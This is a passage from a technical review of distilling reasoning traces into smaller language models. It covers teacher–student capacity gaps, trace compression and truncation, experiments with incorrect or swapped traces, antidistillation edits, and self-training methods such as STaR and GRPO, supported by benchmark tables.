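| Llama, 70 billion | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and all larger students did better with long ones. Li, Yue and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. Teacher size mattered less. The small teacher was better only for the three students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

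Single rows of the table are noisy because each student answered each question only once, and AIME 2024, with 30 problems, counts as much towards the average as MATH, with 5,000. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 3.1 points lower with long traces, and two AIME problems account for 1.3 of those points. The steady trend across model sizes is more convincing than any single row.

Earlier training also affects the gap, which was much smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics than for the general model of that size. That may be one reason why DeepSeek's smallest student, which also started from a mathematics model, learned so well from R1's traces. The 3-billion threshold is probably specific to small datasets. These students had only a few thousand examples, whereas in the much larger experiment of Boizard and colleagues, long traces were better for mathematics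 from about 1.5 billion parameters.

To remedy this, Li, Yue and colleagues proposed Mix Distillation, which combines one difficult trace with every four easy ones. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9 when trained on a mixture of long and short traces, compared with 43.4 on short traces alone. It scored 45.8 on a mixture of traces from the large and small teachers, compared with 39.7 and 39.4 when trained on traces from only one of them. The 3-billion-parameter Llama student gained about two points.

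Later experiments cast doubt on this remedy. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) noticed that the original program updated the parameters after every 20 examples for the mixtures but after every 2 for the other runs, so the mixtures got a tenth as many updates. With batches of 20, a 7-billion-parameter student trained only on the large teacher's solutions did at least as well as one trained on the mixture. Lan and colleagues also repeated the method, with one batch size for every run. The mixture of long and short traces now scored lower than short traces alone (34.6 against 37.8 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, and 28.6 against 30.7 for a Llama student of the same size). The mixture of teachers still beat short traces by about one point.

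### Comparison with the untrained student

Kajitsuka and colleagues also raise the more basic objection that the original study compared trained students only with one another, not with the same students before training. When they added that baseline, using the published data and code, they found that distillation had lowered the scores in most configurations. The table above therefore mostly compares larger and smaller drops in score. Scores fell less for students trained with fewer updates, so the training may have moved well-tuned models away from good parameters, though Kajitsuka and colleagues leave the cause open.

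They also object that the original study kept only the problems both teachers had solved. This filter makes the comparison of writing styles fairer, but it removes a practical advantage of strong teachers, who solve more problems.

For a more realistic test, they chose 15 BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which teachers outscored students by more than 30 points on average when both saw a few worked examples in the prompt. Each teacher supplied all its correct solutions. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One comparison used teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, and the other used two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one that wrote short traces and one that wrote long traces.

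Distillation now reliably helped on 11 tasks when the teachers differed in size and on 10 when they differed in the length of their traces. Kajitsuka and colleagues counted a task as having a capacity gap if the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students but lost this advantage as students grew. They found a gap in 8 of the 11 tasks in the size comparison, but in only 2 of the 10 in the trace-length comparison.

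So the gap remains after the comparison with the untrained student, but here the size of the teacher mattered more than the length of the traces, the reverse of the mathematics experiments. The paper's summary is that the gap "does not consistently dominate", which might suggest a smaller share than eight tasks out of eleven. But each task had only about 100 test questions, and most results come from a single run. When the researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds, no gap was consistent across the seeds.

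The stronger teacher did have a clear advantage on tasks where the two differed widely in accuracy. In one task, completing a sequence of brackets, the 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 90 of the 150 training problems and the 14-billion-parameter teacher solved 49. The stronger teacher's students scored 18.5 points higher on average. When both groups of students trained only on problems that both teachers had solved, the difference shrank to 3.25 points, so most of the advantage came from having more examples.

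Kajitsuka and colleagues advise developers to check first that distillation improves on the untrained student. If it does, and one teacher is much more accurate than the other, they should use the more accurate one. The comparison with a few worked examples is a quick preliminary check, because distillation was unreliable where teachers led by less than 30 points. On a counting task with a lead of 28.9 points, distillation reduced a 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 82% to between 40% and 56%, depending on the teacher.

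### Prefix recovery

A choice between teachers treats all of a teacher's traces alike. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, test each trace separately, before any training. They take a solution known to be correct, reveal the first 25% of it to the student and let the student write the rest four times. They do the same with 50% and 75% revealed, and a program checks the final answers. The trace's prefix recovery for that student is the share of the twelve attempts that succeed:

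> R_s(y) = (1 / 3K) Σ_f Σ_k V(first part f of y, followed by the student's k-th continuation)

Here K is 4, f runs over the three fractions, and V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For the pens problem, a student might see "12 × 6 = 72." and have to get from there to 52.

Li, Guo and colleagues measured this on 1,000 traces with three Qwen3 students. Half of the traces were "robust" and half "fragile", according to how readily a student already found the answer, and the two groups had similar lengths. Average recovery was 71.0% for the student with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5% for 1.7 billion and 91.9% for 4 billion. Most of the improvement came from the fragile traces, where recovery rose from 48.0% with the smallest student to 84.8% with the largest, compared with a rise from 94.0% to 99.1% on the robust ones. The averages depend on the even split, so they don't estimate recovery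 on an ordinary dataset.

Unlike the teacher's size, the recovery score can distinguish between two correct traces from the same teacher. It can also show where in a trace the difficulty lies. For the smallest student, robust traces led fragile ones by 66 points when 25% of the solution was visible, and by 23 points when 75% was visible. Many fragile traces therefore contain a hard step in the middle, after which the student can complete the rest.

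Recovery is also meant to predict which students will gain from training on the teacher's full probabilities. Li, Guo and colleagues trained students to minimise the reverse KL divergence, KL(p_S ‖ p_T), at every token. This penalises the student for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the student with 0.6 billion parameters gained 4.3 points and the 1.7-billion student gained 2.6. The 4-billion student gained nothing, and the 8-billion student lost a point. In a separate experiment, reverse KL outperformed the ordinary loss by 15.8 points on fragile traces and 8.8 on stable ones.

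They also measured, for each trace, how much the gradients of the ordinary loss and the reverse KL differ in direction. For the smaller students, this difference was greater on fragile traces. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter teacher with an 8-billion-parameter one hardly changed the ranking of traces by this difference for the smallest student (a rank correlation of 0.93) and changed it moderately for the 1.7-billion-parameter student (0.65). Which traces are difficult seems to depend more on the student than on the teacher.

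The link between recovery and training gains is less certain. Training updated only a small set of added parameters in the two larger students, using LoRA, but all the parameters in the smaller ones. The larger students' teachers were also only about twice their size, while the smallest student's teacher was almost three times its size. Either difference could have reduced the larger students' gains. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest rewriting traces with low recovery but do not test whether this produces better students. A method that needs less computation might work nearly as well, since a trace's length and the student's existing chance of reaching the answer explain 60% of the variation in recovery.

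### Rewriting traces in the student's own words

Several methods adapt the traces to the student. Kim and colleagues have the teacher and student write them together. The teacher proposes each token, and it stays if the student gives it a probability of at least 1%. Otherwise the student picks a token from its own distribution. The researchers make 16 attempts at each problem and keep a correct one.

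They tried this on the s1 problems with Qwen3-0.6B as the student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The pair solved only 180 of the 1,000 problems. For the rest, the training data contained the first 128 tokens of a failed attempt. The student averaged 25.95% on four tests before training, 20.64% after training on R1's traces and 27.21% after training on the joint traces. The 7-billion teacher's unaltered traces hurt the student as much as R1's did, so using a smaller teacher did not help here.

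Much of the drop was on GPQA Diamond, where the score fell from 24.8%, about the level of guessing, to 12.9%. The student probably often failed to give an answer. Training on the joint traces raised the score on this test to 26.8%, still close to guessing, and that rise accounted for two fifths of the gain from those traces. When the student trained on its own correct solutions, which contained no improbable tokens, its average stayed at 25.8%. Removing improbable tokens seems to prevent the drop, and the small gain depends on the teacher's contribution.

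The joint traces suit only the student that helped to write them. Traces made with Qwen3-0.6B lowered the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 39.3% to 34.8%, while traces made with the larger model itself raised it to 41.8%. A 1-billion-parameter Llama student rose only from 8.50% to 8.59%, even with its own traces. Repeating the procedure with the trained student lowered scores substantially. The method also requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens.

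### Interpolating between two teachers

Lan and colleagues change the teacher. They take two models with the same architecture, the reasoning model QwQ-32B and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and average their parameters:

> Θ_λ = λ Θ_instruct + (1 − λ) Θ_reasoning

As λ rises from 0 to 1, the solutions become steadily shorter. Five values of λ from 0.2 to 1 give five candidate solutions for each problem. After discarding wrong ones, the program picks the candidate with the highest score

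> Σ_i S_i (1 − U_i)^4 / Σ_i S_i

where S_i is −ln of the student's probability for token i, and U_i is the total probability of all the tokens that the student ranks above it. The score is high when the tokens that surprise the student are still among those it considers likely.

Over seven tests, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 40.2% with this method, against 37.8% with short traces and 32.3% with long ones. A Llama student of the same size averaged 32.9%, against 30.7% with short traces and 27.7% with long ones. On five of the tests, the Qwen student averaged 47.1% with the selected traces and 44.0% with traces picked at random from the same correct candidates. Lan and colleagues also tried the method from Jiang, Lu and colleagues' *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, which introduces long traces gradually. It did worse than short traces alone.

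The comparison leaves out the students as they were before distillation. Both students are instruction-tuned models trained on MATH problems, the setting in which Kajitsuka and colleagues found that distillation usually does harm. The method may therefore only reduce that harm. It also needs access to the parameters of two compatible teachers, and the student has to score every candidate.

### Compressing traces

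Another model can also shorten the traces after the teacher has written them. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two large teachers and had two other models rewrite them, keeping the essential steps. The rewritten traces averaged 9% to 21% of the original length. Training on them was 2 to 7.6 times faster, and the students' reasoning became 3 to 19 times shorter.

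Training on the compressed traces lowered accuracy in every case. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 86.6% after training on the original traces and 83.4% or 81.7% on the compressed ones, depending on which model had rewritten them. A 20-billion-parameter student lost up to 7.7 points. Even a 0.8-billion-parameter student, trained with LoRA, did best with the originals, scoring 52.8% compared with 50.6% and 50.0% on the compressed ones.

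That last result conflicts with the learnability gap, and the much larger dataset may explain why. The student also trained on far more tokens with the original traces, because each run made one pass through its data. But students trained on original traces more often failed to finish their answers, reaching the 8,192-token limit on up to 15.4% of questions. Compression usually reduced these failures, but in one run with the 0.8-billion-parameter student, 23.1% of answers reached the limit despite the short training examples.

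### Training on part of the trace

The simplest way to shorten a trace is to cut it off. In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) truncated the combined sequence of question, trace and answer. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters trained on only the first half reached, on average, 91% of the AIME accuracy of students trained on full sequences, using about half the time and memory. In the worst case they reached 75%. Training on the second half gave much lower scores.

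When a language model located the first correct derivation of the answer in sampled traces, it was usually near the middle. Most of what followed was checking and restating. On such traces, the 75% prefix in a recovery test would often already contain the answer. Chen and colleagues also found that excluding the question and final answer from the loss made little difference, but excluding the trace lowered accuracy drastically.

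Truncation reduces the compute needed for training but did not help the smallest students. Those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters stayed near their original scores however much of each sequence they were trained on. The training examples were all shorter than about 4,000 tokens, so longer traces might need a different cut. More severe cuts do more damage. Griot and colleagues cut original traces to the length of their shortest compressed versions and kept the answers. This was clearly worse than compression for the 8-billion-parameter Llama students, but about as good for the 9- and 20-billion-parameter students.

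The best place to cut a trace also depends on how hard the problem is. *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment* (2026) reports that longer prefixes help students on hard problems but long traces can mislead them on easy ones, so it sets the prefix length separately for each trace. On-policy training avoids the mismatch between the student and the teacher's text, because the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) combines on-policy training with truncation by stopping the student's output early.

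## Which properties of a reasoning trace help the student

A student can learn from traces that someone has shortened, cut off or rewritten, so the benefit can't depend on the teacher's exact text. Four main properties might explain it. The first is correct content, since a student that trains on "12 × 6 = 72. 72 − 20 = 52" practises correct multiplication and subtraction. The second is the form of the reasoning. A student might learn to split problems into steps, check them and start again after a mistake, whatever the numbers are. The third is extra computation. A transformer runs once for every token it writes, so a trace gives it more processing before it answers, even if the words are irrelevant. The fourth is consistency, because examples that all follow one pattern are easier to learn from than a mixture.

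Researchers can test each candidate property by damaging it and leaving the others intact. For the pens problem, they could put false arithmetic before the right answer, scramble the steps, or use the trace from a different problem.

### Mazes with the wrong traces

Programs can't reliably check reasoning in ordinary language. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore used mazes, where a program can check every step. Each maze is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, some of them walls, and the model has to write a list of moves from a start cell to a goal. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored, and always explores the cell n with the lowest value of

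> f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

g(n) is the number of moves from the start to cell n, and h(n) is the distance from n to the goal if there were no walls. The trace records the coordinates, g(n) and h(n) of each cell that A* adds to the list or finishes exploring.

The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights. Each trained on 500,000 mazes from one of two generators. Wilson's algorithm makes mazes without loops. The other generator, from an earlier project called Searchformer, scatters walls at random, so its mazes can contain loops. For the "swapped" training data, the researchers kept every maze and its correct solution but replaced its trace with one from another maze. They tested the models on 1,000 mazes of each of five types, including three that neither generator produces. The table gives the percentage of valid plans.

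| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, answer only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

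Training on traces swapped in from unrelated mazes raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0% to 83.3%, slightly more than training on correct traces did. The advantage of swapped traces was largest for models trained on Searchformer mazes. Those models solved 95.4% of the cave-like Drunkard's walk mazes after training on swapped traces and 62.1% after training on correct ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated this with different starting parameters, the scores were 87.8% and 66.3%. The models trained on swapped traces never produced a trace that was valid for the maze they were given. Reinforcement learning on another 10,000 Wilson mazes then raised accuracy to 99.5% for the swapped-trace model and 89.6% for the correct-trace model.

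Swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy. With 50,000 training mazes, accuracy on Wilson mazes was 64.7% when a quarter of the traces were swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. When all were swapped, accuracy was at least as high as with correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model can learn to use traces that are always relevant or to ignore traces that never are, but neither strategy works well when the training data mixes the two.

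They also suggest that a trace may work like an addition to the prompt. On this view, a useful trace r for a question x is any text for which

> P(solved | x, r) > P(solved | x)

and nothing in this condition requires r to be true or readable.

The reason irrelevant traces help so much is less clear. They still contain moves between neighbouring cells and show how distances change, so a model trained from scratch can learn the grid's geometry from them. They also provide far more training tokens than a plan alone, and they let the model do more computation before it answers. Replacing the traces with meaningless filler of the same length would help separate these explanations, but the study did not include that comparison.

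Producing correct traces is also harder, because the model has to carry out a long search without a mistake. Across all five maze types, about 36% of the traces from the Wilson model trained on correct traces were malformed, compared with 10% for the swapped model. For the Searchformer models, the figures were 31% and 4%. The swapped models may do better partly because they only need to produce a plausible trace. The models trained on correct traces also had not learned A* as a general method. In an experiment that sorted mazes by the length of the A* trace, one such model solved 67.8% of new mazes within its training range of up to 3,500 tokens, but only 16.2% of those that needed traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

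### Wrong traces in question answering

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), from the same group at Arizona State University, describes a similar test on pretrained models. The models had to answer questions from a given text. In one example, they had to identify who else employed a man while he worked for Haigazian University, using a list of his jobs with their dates. The researchers used a fixed rule to produce two-step traces, which first named the type of question ("during", in this case) and then quoted the relevant fact. For the incorrect traces, they substituted a wrong type and a wrong fact but kept the right answer.

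The three datasets are CoTemp QA, which contains questions about overlapping periods; MARCO, which contains real search queries; and bAbI, which contains simple puzzles about short stories. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Dataset | Student | Answer only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Llama, 1 billion | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
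| CoTemp QA | Llama, 8 billion | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Llama, 1 billion | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| MARCO | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| bAbI | Llama, 1 billion | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |
| bAbI | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |

Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons and lost in three. Training on answers alone beat correct traces in five of the seven. Some of the differences are tiny, such as 94.4% versus 95.2% on bAbI, a gap of three questions. But the 11-point advantage of incorrect traces for the Qwen student on CoTemp QA is too large to dismiss as chance, and so is the 8-point advantage of correct traces for the Llama student on bAbI.

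The students often seem to have answered without relying on the trace. On bAbI, those trained on correct traces quoted the right facts for only about 25% of questions but answered 94% correctly. On MARCO, students trained on wrong facts even quoted the right ones more often than students trained on correct facts (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen, and 43.9% against 21.4% for Llama). Bhambri and colleagues don't explain this result, which makes the comparison between correct and incorrect traces harder to interpret. The traces were also short, at about 45 tokens on CoTemp QA, and involved looking up a fact rather than working anything out.

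The same study tested whether traces that people find clear are better for training. It compared the rule-based traces with R1's traces for the CoTemp QA questions, and with GPT-4o-mini's summaries and explanations of R1's traces. A hundred people, 25 for each kind of trace, each rated five examples from 1 to 5. The rule-based traces scored 4.86 on whether the reasoning helped people understand the model's conclusion, and R1's traces scored 3.31, with the summaries and explanations in between. People also rated R1's traces as much more mentally demanding than the rule-based ones (4.65 against 2.31).

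For training, the order was nearly reversed. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B, and the rule-based traces gave the lowest. This is direct evidence that plausible explanations aren't necessarily useful ones. R1's traces were also much longer and came from a far more capable reasoner, so the result doesn't show that obscurity helps.

### Damaging long mathematical traces

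The traces behind recent gains in mathematics are much longer and contain real derivations. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 4,618 such traces generated by QwQ-32B-Preview, altered them in various ways, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen student on each version. The student averaged 54.2% on four mathematics tests before training and 66.3% after training on the unaltered traces.

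Damaging the content of the traces did surprisingly little harm. Training on the same number of traces with wrong final answers gave 63.1%, consistent with Guha and colleagues' finding that filtering out wrong answers hardly helps. The student scored 64.2% when half of all digits were replaced with random ones and 62.0% when 70% were replaced, but only 2.7% when all were.

That collapse suggests how the student coped with the smaller doses. Suppose a program picks 70% of the digits at random and replaces each with a random digit from 0 to 9, which will be the original one time in ten. At any position, the right digit then appears with probability

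> 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

and each of the nine wrong digits with probability 0.07. A student that learns these proportions will still consider the right digit five times as likely as any other. When every digit is random, all ten have a probability of 0.1 and nothing is left to learn. The experiment therefore shows that training can average out random errors, but not that correct numbers are unnecessary.

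To damage the form of the traces, the researchers had another language model split each one into steps, starting a new step wherever the reasoning backtracked, returned to check earlier work or changed direction. They then shuffled the steps, deleted some or inserted irrelevant ones, but never changed the final written solution.

| Share of steps affected | Shuffled | Deleted | Irrelevant steps inserted |
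|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 62.3 | 62.3 | 63.7 |
| 67% | 57.2 | 53.5 | 52.0 |
| 100% | 56.1 | 49.5 | 44.5 |

The averages are noisy because two of the four tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, have only 30 and 40 problems. Removing 20% of the sentences with words such as "wait" lowered the average to 62.3%, but removing 50% lowered it only to 65.9%. Differences of three or four points therefore mean little, but the drops of 9 to 22 points in the lower two rows of the table are much harder to explain by chance.

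The student trained on traces with two thirds of their steps deleted wrote nine times as many tokens as it had before training and used words such as "wait" 45 times as often, but it scored 53.5%, slightly below its original score. Copying the style of a reasoning model and using more computation were not enough to improve the score, because the training traces also have to show how one step leads to the next.

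Li, Cao and colleagues summarise their results by saying that structure matters and content does not. But the two are hard to separate in a mathematical argument. If a step that uses the number 72 comes before the step that derives it, the order is wrong, but the number also appears with no apparent source. Inserting an irrelevant step does similar damage. "Structure" here includes the logical connection between steps, which many people would count as part of the content.

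The student also learned the new habits with LoRA, which updated less than 5% of its parameters, and did about as well as when training updated all of them. This fits the idea that the traces draw out abilities the model already has.

In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on fewer than 920 examples. The distilled model reasoned better than the base model and better than models trained from that base by reinforcement learning alone. It also used connecting words and human-sounding expressions much more often. Hu and colleagues link its success to two behaviours: trying several approaches or perspectives, and keeping track of its own reasoning. Their evidence comes from counting what the models wrote, so it can't establish that these behaviours caused the improvement. Li, Cao and colleagues' keyword experiment suggests that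 the words themselves are not the cause, because they still got 63.0% after removing every sentence that contained the keywords.

### Edits meant to prevent distillation

Companies that want to show users their models' reasoning without helping competitors can use antidistillation, which changes a trace so that people can still follow it but a student learns less from it. An edit that works has removed something students need, so these methods provide further evidence about which properties help.

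Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, made two changes. They removed remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and they moved intermediate conclusions in front of the working that supports them. The pens trace would become

> 52 pens are left. There are 72 pens at first, because 12 × 6 = 72. Then 72 − 20 = 52.

This order is no harder for a person to read, and mathematicians routinely state a result before proving it. But a language model has to write tokens in order. A student trained on this text must produce 52 before it has written 72, so it again predicts first and explains afterwards.

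Most of the 31 respondents in a survey considered the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals, but students trained on them did much worse. Average scores across mathematics, programming and science tests fell from 32.4% to 25.9% for a student with 1.5 billion parameters, from 60.8% to 49.8% for one with 14 billion and from 69.8% to 63.7% for one with 32 billion. More data did not make up the difference, as a 7-billion-parameter student scored 42.3% with about 17,000 rewritten traces and 43.6% with 114,000, compared with 49.9% with 17,000 original traces.

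The rewritten traces contain nearly the same facts as the originals, so correct content alone can't explain the originals' value. Ding and colleagues tested their two edits only in combination. They argue that expressions such as "Wait" matter because the student model assigns them low probability, the same property that Kim and colleagues blamed for harming very small students. But Li, Cao and colleagues found that removing such words did little harm, so the change of order probably caused most of the damage.

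In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) deleted whole sentences from reasoning traces. They targeted "thought anchors", sentences that have an unusually strong influence on the rest of a trace. To find them, they looked for attention heads that repeatedly attend to the same few earlier sentences, and scored each sentence by the attention it received from these heads several sentences later. Their program deleted between 5 and 30 high-scoring sentences per trace, starting with those that express doubt, make plans or check results, because these contain few facts about the problem.

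Students trained on the edited traces generally did worse on MATH and GSM8K, especially when more sentences were removed. Deleting the same number of random sentences had a much smaller effect, so the loss of text can't be the main reason. But the targeted deletions made no difference on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, and on MATH they did not hurt the weakest student, which scored low to begin with. Heavy deletion also made the traces harder to read. A language model rated the MATH traces from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.62 for the originals to 4.05 after 10 deletions and 2.56 after 30.

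Hartman and colleagues also tested whether students acquire the teacher's anchors. They ran a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student on the same 128 traces and compared how the two models' attention ranked the sentences. Training the student on the teacher's MATH traces raised the rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.78, and the average overlap between the two models' top five sentences from 0.33 to 0.41. Distillation brought the student's attention closer to the teacher's, but most of the agreement was there beforehand. The comparison can't show whether the shift in attention improves the student's answers.

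### Does the student have to write the trace?

If the benefit comes from what the student learns during training, it might be able to answer without writing the trace at all. Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, tested this with two copies of the same model. The teacher copy sees the question and the first part of a correct trace, and the student copy sees only the question. The student writes a response y, and training pulls its probabilities towards the teacher's at every token:

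> L = Σ_t KL( p_S(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_T(· | x, first part of r, y_<t) )

The teacher acts as if part of the reasoning were already done, so the student learns to start from that point. The hidden part can range from none of the trace to all of it.

With Qwen3-4B on the school maths problems of GSM8K, hiding the entire trace worked well. The student scored about 92% with an eighth of the teacher's tokens, compared with 86% before training and 94% for the teacher. But hiding the entire trace hurt the student on graph colouring, where the model must assign colours to points so that no two connected points match. Its score fell to 12%, from 29% before training. When 30% to 70% of the trace was hidden, students scored 96% to 98%, above the teacher's 92%.

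On GSM8K, the student wrote nearly 300 tokens, an eighth of the teacher's length but enough for a short worked solution. On graph colouring, it wrote about 70 tokens, little more than the list of colours. The GSM8K result therefore shows that easy arithmetic doesn't require long exploration, but not that the student can do without written steps. Hiding reasoning also didn't cause all of the shortening, since on GSM8K a student trained with none of the trace hidden wrote about as little as one trained with 70% hidden.

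On graph colouring, written reasoning mattered most for problems unlike those in training. A student trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on only the solutions scored 88.7% on graphs like those in its training data, so it could often find a colouring without written reasoning. But it scored 11.4% and 26.2% on two sets of harder graphs that need six colours. A student fine-tuned on the last 30% of each trace as well as the solution scored 52.7% and 72.1% on those two sets. With the on-policy method, also with 70% of each trace hidden, the scores were 79.5% and 88.3%.

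More tokens are not always better. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to make models drop low-confidence parts of their reasoning. This cut an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers by about three quarters, from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while its average on four mathematics tests barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.7%. However, the tests cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, which put the longer answers at a disadvantage, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 3.5 points after similar training.

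### When correct content should matter

Given a question x and a trace r, a student draws its answer from p(ŷ | x, r). If it can already find the answer from x alone, r hardly changes this distribution, and errors in r do little harm. This is probably the case on bAbI, where students trained on answers alone scored over 96%. If the student needs intermediate results, it has to take them from the trace, and relying on a false one, such as "12 × 6 = 62", will give it a wrong answer.

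A second experiment in the maze study supports this. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* traces written as English sentences. The table again gives the percentage of valid plans.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Answer only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
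| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Valmeekam and colleagues call these results preliminary and largely consistent with their main experiment, since training on swapped traces greatly improved on the untrained model. But training on answers alone also improved on it, and beat swapped traces on four of the five types of maze. The large benefit of irrelevant traces in the main experiment seems to depend on starting from random parameters. Correct traces made almost no difference where answers alone were sufficient. They helped most on depth-first mazes, where they raised accuracy from 78.2% to 99.3% and every correct plan followed a valid trace. On the Drunkard's walk mazes, however, answers alone did best, and only a third of the correct plans followed a valid trace. The student trained on correct traces probably made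 mistakes in its search on these unfamiliar layouts, as the smaller models often did.

Developers nearly always start from a pretrained model, so this experiment is closer to their situation than the one that started from random parameters. But it is a single run on one artificial task, and the model's pretraining data may have included maze problems.

The kind of error should matter as well. Random digits, traces from other mazes and arbitrarily chosen wrong facts have no pattern that a student could learn and apply to new problems, but a teacher's real mistakes often do. If a teacher always subtracts before it multiplies, the wrong number will be the most probable one in the training data, and more examples will reinforce the mistake. These experiments provide little evidence about such errors, so the students' tolerance for false content is no reason to trust a teacher with a consistent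 misconception.

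## Training a model on its own reasoning

A student model can write its own reasoning and learn from feedback on it, instead of copying a teacher's traces. The feedback may come from a program that checks the answer, a stronger teacher, or a copy of the student that has the solution in its prompt.

### Keeping what reaches the right answer

*STaR* (2022), by Zelikman and colleagues, introduced an early version that needs only questions, their answers and a few worked examples. Prompted with the examples, the model writes a rationale and an answer for each question, and a program keeps the rationales that reach the correct answer. When the model answers incorrectly, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a rationale that leads to it. Fine-tuning on both sets of rationales, without the hints, produces a better model, which then repeats the process.

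With the hint, the model can write training rationales for problems it can't yet solve. But it writes these rationales to fit a known answer, and the program still checks only the answer.

The first round also works only if the model already does better than chance. It failed with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, even on arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, guessing is right half the time, so many poor rationales pass the filter. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, reports that such training often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

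### Learning from failures as well

STaR throws away wrong attempts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses them. In the version that DeepSeek used for R1, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes G attempts at a question, and each attempt i earns a reward r_i, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its advantage is

> A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

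Suppose a model tries the pens problem 16 times and succeeds once. The correct attempt has an advantage of about 3.9, and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.26. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct attempt and lowers the probability of every token in the others, in proportion to these advantages. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for moving far from a reference version of itself.

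DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, from its large V3 base model, without worked solutions. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and the reward depended only on the answer and the format. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also became much longer, although the model was not rewarded for length.

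A model that rarely succeeds gets little from this procedure. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

> 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

A group of 16 attempts changes the model only if some succeed and some fail. The chance of this is 93% at V3's starting accuracy of 15.6%, but 15% when accuracy is 1% and under 2% when it is 0.1%. A weak model therefore uses most of its computation on attempts that don't change it. The same happens when problems are too easy. Even a mixed group gives only coarse feedback, because a response of several thousand tokens gets one score, and a wrong step in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as a right one.

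### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning alone with training on R1's traces, using the base model of its 32-billion-parameter Qwen student. After more than 10,000 training steps, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the one trained on R1's traces. It also scored lower in programming (40.2% against 57.2% on LiveCodeBench) and science (55.0% against 62.1% on GPQA Diamond), and slightly lower on MATH-500 (91.6% against 94.3%).

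The result favours distillation for anyone with access to a strong reasoning model. Reinforcement learning is still needed, since R1 acquired its own reasoning mainly that way.

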